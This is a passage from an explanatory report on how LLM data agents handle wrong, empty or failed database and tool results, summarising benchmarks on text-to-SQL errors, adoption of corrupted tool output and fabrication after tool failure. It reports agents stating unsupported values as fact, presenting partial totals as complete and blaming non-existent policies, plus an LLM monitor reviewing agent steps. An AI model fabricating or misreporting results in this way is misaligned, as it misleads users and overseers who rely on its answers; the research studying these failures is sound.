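Nulls cause subtler losses. `SUM` skips them, which is usually harmless, but any arithmetic with a null gives null. If the shop had a `discount` column that was empty for orders without a discount, `SUM(amount - discount)` would leave out every order sold at full price.

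Null values can also make comparisons leave out rows. In SQL a comparison with null is neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. Suppose a fourth customer, with no country on record, spends 80 euros. Neither `country = 'DE'` nor `country <> 'DE'` matches that customer, so German and non-German revenue come to 300 and 500 euros, while total revenue is 880.

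Stanford's *LLMs and SQL*, a page from a database course, uses the question of which users don't listen to Taylor Swift to show how joins and nulls interact. Three of the four users have played her songs along with other music, and the fourth, Pluto, has played nothing. One query joins users to the songs they played and keeps rows where the artist isn't Taylor Swift or is missing. It returns all four users, because each of the three fans has also played something else. A second query lists everyone who has played Taylor Swift and then excludes them, which correctly leaves Pluto. Without the clause for missing artists, the first query would return the three fans and drop Pluto, the only correct answer.

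Current models still produce totals that are wrong in these ways, though usually for less basic reasons. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and exported its records to a database of 235 tables. Because they generated the data, they know the true figures without relying on an annotator. They tested 47 combinations of 14 models and various levels of reasoning effort. The models could use both SQL and Python, so a wrong figure may not come from a single query.

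One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent in January. The true number was 14,541,453, but 29 of the 47 runs returned exactly 13,575,751, about 7% too low. That is the number of reports in the database, which keeps only one check-in per hour from idle couriers although the app sends one every half hour. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to reconstruct the missing records but counted the wrong kind of event, and its answer was 48.7% too high.

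Another task was to count the orders turned away because kitchens were full. The correct count was 5,811, but 27 runs gave 12,580 and the other 20 gave 1,531. Tomitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the task was partly to blame. When they explained that the task meant refusals by the platform, not by the restaurant, 18 of the 47 runs gave the correct count.

An error that is small overall can still change the result for one part of the data. A third task compared discount offers with plain reminders, separately for members and non-members of a loyalty scheme. Twelve runs used the dates on each customer's contract to decide who was a member. But a declined card payment suspends the benefits after seven days, and the contract doesn't show an end date until the cancellation about two weeks later, so these runs counted suspended customers as members. This overstated the notifications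 sent to members by only 0.9%, but it reversed the result of the comparison among members for one of the 31 offers.

### Why graph databases hide more errors

A relational database can reject `customers.nation` because someone had to declare the columns of `customers` before storing anything in it. Graph databases that use Cypher usually have no such requirement. Two nodes with the same label can have different properties, and an absent property reads as null. A query that uses an unknown label is therefore valid and finds nothing.

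Cypher also differs from SQL in its arithmetic, because its sum over no rows is 0. In a graph version of the shop, four mistakes end in the same plausible figure:

| Mistake | SQL | Cypher |
|---|---|---|
| table or label that doesn't exist | error message | 0 |
| `nation` for `country` | error message | 0 |
| 'Germany' for 'DE' | null | 0 |
| `PLACED` relationship reversed | no equivalent here | 0 |

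Neo4j, the best-known Cypher database, attaches a warning to the result when a query contains a name it doesn't recognize. The warning is separate from the rows, so a system that passes only the rows to the model loses it. A query that reverses a relationship between known labels doesn't trigger this warning, because it contains no unknown names.

Graph queries can still fail loudly, and a weak model's often do. Ranganath and Raghavendra (2026), in *PIPE-Cypher*, built a set of questions on two Neo4j databases, one of financial transactions and one of a social network. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the schema and 296 of the questions. A separate checking program found that 96.3% of its queries were grammatical and 91.6% fitted the schema, but only 18.9% returned the right answer. The 240 wrong queries break down as follows:

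| Outcome | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ran, wrong answer | 125 | 52% |
| failed when run | 79 | 33% |
| didn't fit the schema | 25 | 10% |
| ungrammatical | 11 | 5% |

The third that failed outright may not be strong evidence against the idea that graph databases hide errors. Ranganath and Raghavendra suggest that unsupported operators and badly written values caused those failures, and a stronger model makes these mistakes less often. In Chen and Ozsoy's test of GPT-5.4 mini, about five in six wrong Cypher queries ran. The checking program caught the 10% that didn't fit the schema, but the database might have run many of them without an error. In a separate count of errors in the test queries, there were 25 relationships in the wrong direction, 12 grammatical errors, and 9 wrong names and values.

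The queries that Ranganath and Raghavendra discarded while building the question set show the opposite pattern. Of 4,925 candidates, 486 failed because they returned nothing and four because they wouldn't run. Most candidates came from templates and had already passed several checks, which removed the crude errors. An empty result is sometimes correct, but the pipeline rejected every query that returned one because a question with no answer makes a poor test item.

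### Empty because the fact is missing

An empty result can mean a wrong query or an absent fact, and the two are hardest to tell apart on Wikidata, the public graph of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) had three sizes of the Qwen3 model write queries in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, for 2,870 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The middle-sized model wrote queries that ran for 89.8% of the questions, but only about half of those returned any value. The largest model wrote queries that ran for 79.5% of the questions, and 63.7% of those returned a value. Overall, the largest model found a value for about 51% of the questions and the middle-sized model for about 45%, so comparing them by the share of queries that ran would rank them in the wrong order.

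Wei and colleagues then inspected 15 failures by hand. In half of the errors they verified, the result was empty because Wikidata lacked the fact. When asked who published *Writers & Lovers*, the model found the right book, but Wikidata did not list its publisher. For a question about whether John Prine won a Grammy for *Fair & Square*, Wikidata listed the award but did not link it to the album.

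Even an error message didn't always mean that the query was wrong. Two of the five queries that failed had timed out and worked on a second attempt. With only 15 cases, the percentages mean little, but the cases show that a correct query can return nothing or fail.

A missing fact can also lead to a wrong answer when the model uses the closest available data instead. One question asked who ran fastest in the first 100-metre semi-final at the 2012 Olympics. Wikipedia lists Justin Gatlin, at 9.82 seconds. Wikidata doesn't distinguish the first semi-final from the second, and the query returned Usain Bolt, at 9.87. Wei and colleagues conclude that the result of a query can't be used to tell missing data from a misread question.

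This is less likely in a company database, since a shop normally records all its own orders. But if the German orders failed to load, the correct shop query would return null, as the query with 'Germany' does.

### What a wrong query costs

A wrong query on the shop's four orders costs nothing to run. On very large tables the database may need many machines, and cloud providers charge for the machines' time or for the amount of data read. A query that names a missing column still costs little, because the database rejects it before reading the table. A query with a silent error costs at least as much as a correct one, and sometimes far more. If it omits the date conditions, the database may read every year on record. If it omits the link between orders and customers, the database pairs every order with every customer. Four million orders and one million customers make four trillion pairs,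 and the query may never finish.

Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, measured this on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries over a database that testers can make as large as they like. Going from roughly 10 gigabytes to 1 terabyte on the same machines made one query, number 21, take 13.3 times as long. They express the cost of mistakes as an expected cost per valid result, C/p, where C is the cost of one attempt, including the model's fees, and p is the share of attempts that give a valid result. If one attempt in five works, a user pays for five on average. For query 21 the figures were:

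| Model | Valid attempts | Cost per valid result, 10 GB | Cost per valid result, 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | $0.22 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | $0.47 | $4.48 |

At 1 terabyte, a single attempt with GPT-5.2 cost about $0.90, against $1.20 with the other model, but GPT-5.2's low success rate made a valid result three times as expensive. Both models are from late 2025. The gap between them is rough, because Eizaguirre and colleagues chose queries that models were getting wrong and each success rate comes from ten attempts.

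The formula assumes that the user keeps trying until the result is right, which requires knowing when it is wrong. An error message makes that clear, and a null may too. A user who receives the wrong figure of 350 pays for one query and stops, so the formula overstates the computing bill for silent errors and leaves out any later costs of the wrong figure.

For many workloads the bill is small. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) reports that its experiments with a Gemini model on BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse, issued about 10,300 queries and read 8.2 terabytes, for a total charge of about $51, or half a cent per query. The experimenters also capped each query at 200 gigabytes, which at the same price limits the charge for a single query to about $1.25. No query reached the cap.

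## What the answering model does with a wrong or missing result

Once the database has returned something, the answering model has to turn it into a reply. Whether it can notice a problem depends on what reaches it:

| Case | What the model sees in the shop example | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong result | 350 or 400 | general knowledge, the size of the figure, the query text |
| Empty or incomplete result with no warning | null, 0, no rows, or only some of the rows | a gap where data should be |
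| Reported failure | "no such column: nation" | the message |

The model has only weak clues that a plausible result is wrong. General knowledge doesn't include the shop's revenue, so it can't help the model tell 350 from 300. The size of a figure reveals only large errors. A model that has already seen total revenue of 800 could reject 1,600 for Germany alone, but 400 would look fine. The query text is the best clue, and an agent that wrote the query still has it in its input. The text shows the needless join to `shipments`, but not that the query needs a status condition.

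Seeing the query and its result helped Claude Opus catch wrong answers in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), where it judged answers about a type of solar cell, some of which came from SQL queries. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong SQL answers when it saw only the question and the answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the query and up to 50 rows of the result. An answering model may well notice fewer mistakes, because looking for them was the judge's whole job.

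The reply can also hide the error by describing the calculation wrongly. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have left out trial accounts when its query included them.

### Plausible wrong results

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers falsify the output of a tool, meaning any outside program that a model can call, such as a search engine or a database. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments with 14 models and three tools, none of them a database.

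The first tool was web search. The models had to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to include a chosen wrong answer that fitted the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, the results might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that reads a document and returns a five-sentence summary. Yang and colleagues changed one main claim in the summary, for example by describing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

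The third was a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes. Yang and colleagues gave the models 300 arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided every number in the programs' output by a random factor of up to 2. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is how often a model repeats the corrupted content in its final answer, out of the runs in which that content reached it. The override rate is the adoption rate on only those questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. It therefore shows how often a bad result displaces a right answer. The averages over the 14 models were:

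| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models differed a lot, especially with the code executor. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers, and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. GPT-5.4 mini could solve 93.1% of the problems unaided but gave the wrong number for 49.1% of those.

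Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized. Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on some of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted about half of the wrong answers, with override rates between 33% and 40%. Stronger models released since may do better, but size and skill hadn't solved the problem by then.

The models' own knowledge gave some protection against falsified search results. They adopted wrong answers less often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and less often for papers published before their training data ended than for later ones. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the falsified results.

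When Yang and colleagues made the numbers wrong by a factor of more than 2, and in some cases up to about 100, the adoption rate with the code executor fell only from 35.5% to 24.5%. The models spotted a wrong sign more easily, but when the sign was right, they adopted about half of the wrong numbers even on problems they could solve unaided.

Some models repeated a wrong number even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict. The full reasoning of two Qwen3 models is available. In the runs where they repeated a corrupted number from the code executor, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and contained the correct value 73.0% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%.

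The answers rarely mentioned these doubts. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted content included a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer. So better error detection might not be enough, at least for models like these. An answering model could detect signs that 350 is wrong and still write "Revenue from German customers in 2025 was 350 euros."

How a number reached the models also mattered for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of the corrupted numbers from a tool call, but only 1.8% of the same numbers when they were in the user's message. In the search test, the two routes gave almost the same result. The gap may not carry over to databases, because a model can redo a sum in its reasoning but can't recalculate the shop's revenue without the orders.

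### A misleading tool compared with no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool that sometimes misleads is still better than none. They kept the agent, its instructions and its possible actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing useful.

| Task | Model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
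|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The scores for the combined questions measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every case, scores were much lower with the misleading tool than with no tool. The misleading search results were paragraphs from the wrong pages, which is a harsh test. With more believable wrong paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still below the 22.3 it scored with no results. When only an early result was misleading and later ones were correct, it scored 39.1.

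These models are old, and the comparison needs adjusting for private data. No model can get the shop's revenue right without its database, so a faulty query can't lower the model's accuracy. The harm is that the model confidently answers 350 instead of saying "I don't know", and an accuracy score counts both replies as equally wrong.

Following the tool is usually right, which makes adoption hard to train away. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the opposite mistake, ignoring a returned value, by having tools return values that contradicted what a model had probably memorised. A model passed only if it used the returned value. Of 19 models, 17 ignored the value in fewer than 6% of the tasks that needed a tool. Most of their failures came from not calling the tool. A model that repeated every tool result would never ignore a returned value, but it would have an adoption rate of 100% in the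 test by Yang and colleagues.

Models sometimes replace a database's result with one of their own. *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025) describes a model that wrote a query for a bowler's ID and then continued with 14, although the database returned 8.

### Wrong figures from tables

The closest thing to an experiment on wrong query results is a benchmark called ToxicBench. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small tables of sales, marketing campaigns, stock and clinic records, along with tools to analyse them. Each tool ran correctly, but a program between the tool and the agent altered the output. It might multiply a total, drop a filter (as in the shop query that returns 350) or attach the right amount to the wrong store. The tables stayed correct, so an agent could always have checked the output against them.

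On 34 numerical tasks, averaged over three agent frameworks, success rates fell as follows:

| Model | Unaltered results | Altered results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% | 53% |

The true effect is somewhat larger, because in about a fifth of the runs the agent never made a call whose output the program could alter.

How often the agents missed an error depended heavily on the kind of alteration. When the program multiplied a total, they repeated the wrong figure without any check in 62% of the affected runs, but they never did so when it swapped the meanings of two columns. They missed an amount attached to the wrong store in 55% of runs. Checking the size of the number does not help in that case, because the number is correct.

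The numerical tables had between 4 and 12 rows, so an agent could have printed the whole table and added up a column in its reasoning, but most didn't. With four million orders, an agent can't do this and can only check a result by running another query.

### Empty and incomplete results

An empty result is hard to report honestly because it may be correct. The supply-chain agent described earlier had the data it needed but looked under an empty product letter, so it told users there was no data. *LLMSQL* (2025) describes a query that searched for "twins" where the table had "Twins". Counting the matching rows gave 0 and adding up the attendance gave null, although the correct total was 23,849. The 0 looks like an ordinary answer to a model that sees nothing else.

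In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how four older models handle empty or meaningless results. Singh built 12 simulated business tools, including an order history and a transaction ledger, that marked every call as successful but returned an empty list, a null, a meaningless code or a record without its contents. The models presented the gap as a real finding, for example that a customer had no transactions, in 56.6% of 396 valid replies and acknowledged that the lookup had failed in 43.2%.

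The 56.6% figure depends on a strict definition of fabrication. Singh counted "no profile data available" as fabrication and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. But if a database has no row for a user, "no profile data available" is the better reply, and the models could not tell whether the tool was broken.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, used questions with no such way out. Each asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply, and the tool always returned something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. Reading missing data as zero or "none" also counted. With a typical set of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of 688 questions:

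| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout | error | 0.0% |

The rate for empty results is far below Singh's overall figure, probably in part because the models differ and because it is hard to tell "there is no data" from "I got no data".

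A partial result is more dangerous than an empty one, according to a study that did use real databases. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with several steps each and eight tools, among them SQL queries on SQLite databases, file reading and web requests. They then made one call in each task go wrong in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the correct answer. Over 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended with a correct answer, 37.1% with an honest report of failure or no answer, and 17.3% with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The outcome depended heavily on the fault:

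| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one of the runs with incomplete data, the agent received half of the rows but reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000. The correct total was 48,750. The 38.3% figure is probably too low for results that were actually incomplete, because the fault left the output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred (a result with one row has nothing to cut).

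To check that the content of the result caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues altered the same tool call in three ways. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

A correct query can still lead to a wrong answer if the system passes the model only the first rows of a long result. If the result isn't marked as incomplete and the model adds up the rows it has, the total will be too low.

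### Failures that the tool reports

When the tool reported an error, the Gemini model tested by Sethi and colleagues never made up a value under one set of instructions, and did so at most 1.2% of the time under others. The error report alone was nearly enough to prevent made-up values.

Kaynar and colleagues found a much weaker effect, with fabrication in 16.0% of runs even after an explicit message. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. An agent that needs one account balance and gets a timeout can only report the timeout, while an agent in the middle of a longer task can look elsewhere and piece together a wrong answer from what it finds. The fabrication rate also depended on the model. After a message that the data was unavailable, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated an answer, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs.

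A reported failure is the least worrying kind of error in a generated query, because an agent will normally correct the query and try again before it answers. But the corrected query may contain an error that goes unreported.

### What reduces the problem, and at what cost

The cheapest measure is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three on six models, and also measured accuracy when the tool's results were correct:

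| Instruction | Search: accuracy, correct results | Search: adoption, corrupted results | Code: accuracy, correct results | Code: adoption, corrupted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

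The gains are small. Comparing results with the model's own knowledge worked best for search, but it lowered accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points, and the model has no knowledge of private data to compare results with. Asking for further checks did not lower accuracy on correct results and seems the most promising approach for databases.

Other measures did no better. Labeling the search results as unreliable reduced adoption to 70.3%, but a company's own database is unlikely to carry such a label, since the error is in the query and not the data. Further training helped little, lowering adoption by at most 4.7 points, in one model, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy on correct results.

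Tao and Yin had an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 do the task twice and counted the second answer. Success on altered results rose from 89% to 100%, success on unaltered results stayed at 99%, and the average time rose from 17 to 36 seconds. When they instead showed the agent its first answer and asked it to check that answer, success on altered results was only 90%, although the automatic scoring seems to have missed some correct answers in that test.

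But in that test the program altered only one result, so the second attempt usually got correct data. In a smaller test on public tables, all 48 second attempts that got correct data succeeded, and none succeeded when the data was wrong again. The faulty shop query returns 350 again when rerun, so a second attempt can help only if the model writes a different query.

Sethi and colleagues got the largest improvement with an instruction that makes the model write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. The model has to write FAILED if the tool returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or anything else unusable. This cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. Instructions that asked the model to check the result, but didn't name failure as a possible outcome, brought the rate down only to 4.5% or 6.5%. The status line also worked inside the standard instructions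 of three widely used agent frameworks, where it cut the rates by half to four fifths.

The status line's effect on how models handle correct results is unknown, because every result in that benchmark was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Other evidence suggests that models find it hard to combine proceeding when they should with stopping when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired tasks that an agent should carry out with near-identical ones that it should refuse or question. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Tool failure was one of the paper's eight reasons to stop.

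The problem is more serious with databases, because an empty result can be correct. *Memo-SQL* (2026) gives the example of a query for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics with a newly opened service. Under the status instruction, a model would have to report that correct empty result as a failure. *MCI-SQL* (2026), a system for writing queries, flags results that are null, empty or a count of zero and asks the model to change the query until it gets a valid result. This helps when the query filters on 'Germany' but the database stores 'DE', but it also pushes the model to loosen correct queries. A neutral message, such as "the query ran and matched no rows", would give the model the same information without implying an error.

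Instructions can also have side effects. When Singh added a sentence about protecting privacy to the instructions, replies that blamed a non-existent policy rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. The numbers are small, but after such a reply the user stops asking and nobody learns that the lookup is broken.

In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, instructing agents never to make up values helped little. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and correct answers fell from 45.6% to 44.9%. With incomplete data, the instruction didn't reduce fabrication (38% before, 40% after), presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing. Removing the agents' reasoning before each action had a larger effect, raising fabrication to 25.6%.

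A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also monitored the agents. Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send corrections. Programs then checked whether the figures in the agent's proposed final answer appeared in a tool's output or followed from the returned rows, and the monitor checked that the answer addressed the question. The agent had one chance to revise. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

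The monitor needed about six extra model calls per run and did not improve every agent. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. An earlier version only asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated, and it rejected nearly as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46).

Monitoring did little when the data was incomplete. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor responds only to errors and a shortened result doesn't cause one. The checks on figures have the same weakness. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a similar check that compares the numbers in an answer with the returned rows. It would catch an invented number or a miscopied one, as when the agents in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur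 and colleagues, 2026) cut 2.75065 to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751. It would pass the wrong figure of 350, because the database did return it.

### How far this applies to databases

Few of these experiments used a database:

| Study | Tools | Database calls |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | web search, sub-agent, code executor | none |
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | encyclopedia search, calculator | none |
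| Singh | 12 simulated business tools | imitated, with fixed replies |
| Sethi and colleagues | simulated internal systems | imitated, with fixed replies |
| Tao and Yin | data-analysis tools on small tables | table files, with altered outputs |
| Kaynar and colleagues | eight tools, including SQL on SQLite | real, but pooled with the other tools |

None of these studies gave a model a wrong SQL query along with the result it returns and measured how often the model repeated that result. The adoption rate for silent query errors is therefore unknown. The closest evidence is the solar-cell judge, which accepted a quarter of wrong answers when it could see the query, but it was checking answers it had not written.

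Answering models probably adopt wrong query results often. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models adopted wrong results more often the less they were likely to know about the subject, and they know nothing about a private company's revenue. With the code executor, they could have redone the calculation but still adopted a third of the wrong numbers. Unlike a tool that fails once, a wrong query also gives the same wrong result each time, so repeating the call seems to confirm the error.

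An agent with access to the database can look for the cause of a wrong or missing result. For example, it can list the values in the `status` column, or count the orders before and after a join to see whether the number has gone up. Tao and Yin found that agents usually reached the right answer when they went back to correct data. The newest models may check more often than the ones in these tests.

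The cases described earlier suggest that such checks are often missing or fail. The supply-chain agent reported its empty results as a lack of data, and most runs on the simulated delivery company treated an incomplete count of location reports as complete. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to allow for the missing records, but its answer was further from the truth than those from runs that didn't try.

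## How errors carry from step to step

A user can get the right answer in two ways. The query can return the right result, which the answering model then reports correctly, or it can return a wrong result from which the model arrives at the right answer anyway. Let q be the chance that the query result is right, a the chance of a right answer from a right result, and r the chance of a right answer from a wrong result. Then

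P(right) = q·a + (1 − q)·r.

Suppose 80% of generated queries return the right result (q = 0.80), and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when they do (a = 0.95). If the model never recovers from a wrong result (r = 0), users get the right answer 76% of the time. If it recovers half the time (r = 0.5), they get the right answer 86% of the time, since 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.86.

When a system runs a single query to answer a question about a private database, r is usually close to 0, because the model has no other way of knowing the shop's revenue. It is higher when an agent can look elsewhere, as in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, or when the question tolerates some error. For example, if France brought in 500 euros and someone asks whether France or Germany brought in more, the answer is France whether the query for Germany returns 300, 350 or 400.

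The value of r determines how much better queries help. Each extra point of query accuracy adds a − r points to the accuracy of the answers. With a at 0.95:

| r | Right answers at q = 0.80 | Right answers at q = 0.90 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 85.5% | 9.5 points |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 90.5% | 4.5 points |

Testing on questions the model could have answered without the database makes query errors look less harmful than they would be on private data.

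Like any accuracy score, P(right) doesn't distinguish a wrong figure from an honest "I don't know".

### A system with all three values

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report enough in *STEM* to work out q, a and r for a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. Two small models, trained on the graph's structure, turn the question into a pattern with a blank in it, rather than a Cypher or SPARQL query. For a question about which airport to fly into for Rome, the pattern is Rome joined to a blank by a "nearby airports" link. A search program finds the part of the graph that best fits the pattern, and a larger model writes the answer from that part.

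They tested the system on WebQSP, a set of questions about public facts, and sorted the answers by whether the search had found the right facts:

| Facts found by the search | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.01% | 4.12% |
| Wrong | 7.34% | 5.53% |

The top row adds up to 87.13%, so q is 0.871. Dividing within each row gives a = 83.01 / 87.13 = 0.953 and r = 7.34 / 12.87 = 0.570. With these values, the formula gives the system's overall accuracy of about 90%.

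The answering model was right more often than not even when given the wrong facts. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the model had learned in training. Their finding that GPT-4o answered 61.8% of these questions correctly without the graph is consistent with that explanation. On private data, r would be close to 0, and accuracy would be about 83% if the other values stayed the same.

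Yu and colleagues made a similar table for the plans, meaning the patterns that the two small models wrote. Its four shares add up to 101.5%, so the figures are approximate. About 7.6% of the cases had a wrong plan, and more than three quarters of those still ended in a right answer. Yu and colleagues again attribute the right answers to the answering model's own knowledge, but some of the recovery may have happened in the search. In one of their examples, about the university that the American footballer Russell Wilson attended, the plan used a link named "team" where the graph has one named "school". The search still found the right link because the two names are close in meaning.

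These tables also show that the step blamed for a failure depends on which steps one checks. Only 16% of the wrong answers followed a wrong plan, but 57% followed a wrong search result. Someone who checked only the plans would know that most failures began later, but not whether the search or the answering model caused them.

### From a wrong total to a wrong share

Suppose the shop's owner asks what share of 2025 revenue came from Germany. The agent queries German revenue with the needless join to `shipments` and gets 400. It then queries total revenue correctly and gets 800. It reports 50%, although the correct share is 300 / 800, or 37.5%.

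What the wrong 400 does to the answer depends on the calculation that follows:

| Next calculation | From 300 | From 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's share of 800 | 37.5% | 50% |
| France's lead over Germany | 200 euros | 100 euros |
| Country with more revenue | France | France |

The German total and the share are both a third too high. France's lead is calculated as half its true size, but the ranking of the two countries is still correct.

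The later calculation also affects whether anyone can notice the error. If the agent calculates the French share separately, it gets 500 / 800, or 62.5%, and the two shares add up to 112.5%, which would make a careful reader suspicious. But if the agent subtracts the German share from 100%, the report gives each country 50%, and the figures are consistent.

The agent might also use the faulty join in both queries. Order 101 then counts twice in the total as well, making it 900, and the shares are 44.4% for Germany and 55.6% for France. These are closer to the correct shares than 50% each, and they add up to 100%, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

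### Why step accuracies don't simply multiply

People often estimate the reliability of a long workflow by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, the estimate is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. That is the chance that all five steps are right if their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another.

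Mistakes in a data agent tend to occur together. An agent that counts cancelled orders as revenue will get every revenue query wrong in the same way. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and they always fail together, 95% of runs will have no mistakes. If their mistakes never coincide, each step spoils a different 5% of runs, and only 75% will have none. From the steps' accuracies alone, we can tell only that the chance of a run without mistakes is between 75% and 95%.

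An error in input that several agents share can do far more damage than an error that reaches only one of them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using systems in which agents with different roles pass messages to each other to answer questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Putting a factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while giving the error to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In a database system, the shared input includes the schema and any business definitions, so a wrong definition of revenue there would reach every query.

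Multiplying also treats every mistake as permanent, although a later step can put an earlier one right. Let s be the chance that correct work stays correct through a step, and c the chance that a step corrects wrong work. If p is the chance that the work is correct before a step, the chance afterwards is p·s + (1 − p)·c. This is the formula from the start of the section with different letters, applied once per step. Starting from correct work with s at 0.95:

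| Chance of recovery per step (c) | Correct after 5 steps | Correct after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |

If a system has any chance c of recovering from an error, its accuracy levels off at c / (1 − s + c) instead of falling towards zero. The value of c depends on the type of error. It is high for visible errors, which agents normally repair, but may be close to 0 for silent ones. For these, multiplying the per-step accuracies gives a more realistic estimate.

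### Errors that later steps disguise

A silent error can also become harder to find as the work goes on. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured this on a chain of four agents that write financial reports. The researcher extracts figures from company filings, the analyst computes changes and ratios from them, the writer turns these into prose, and the reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent receives only the text of the one before it.

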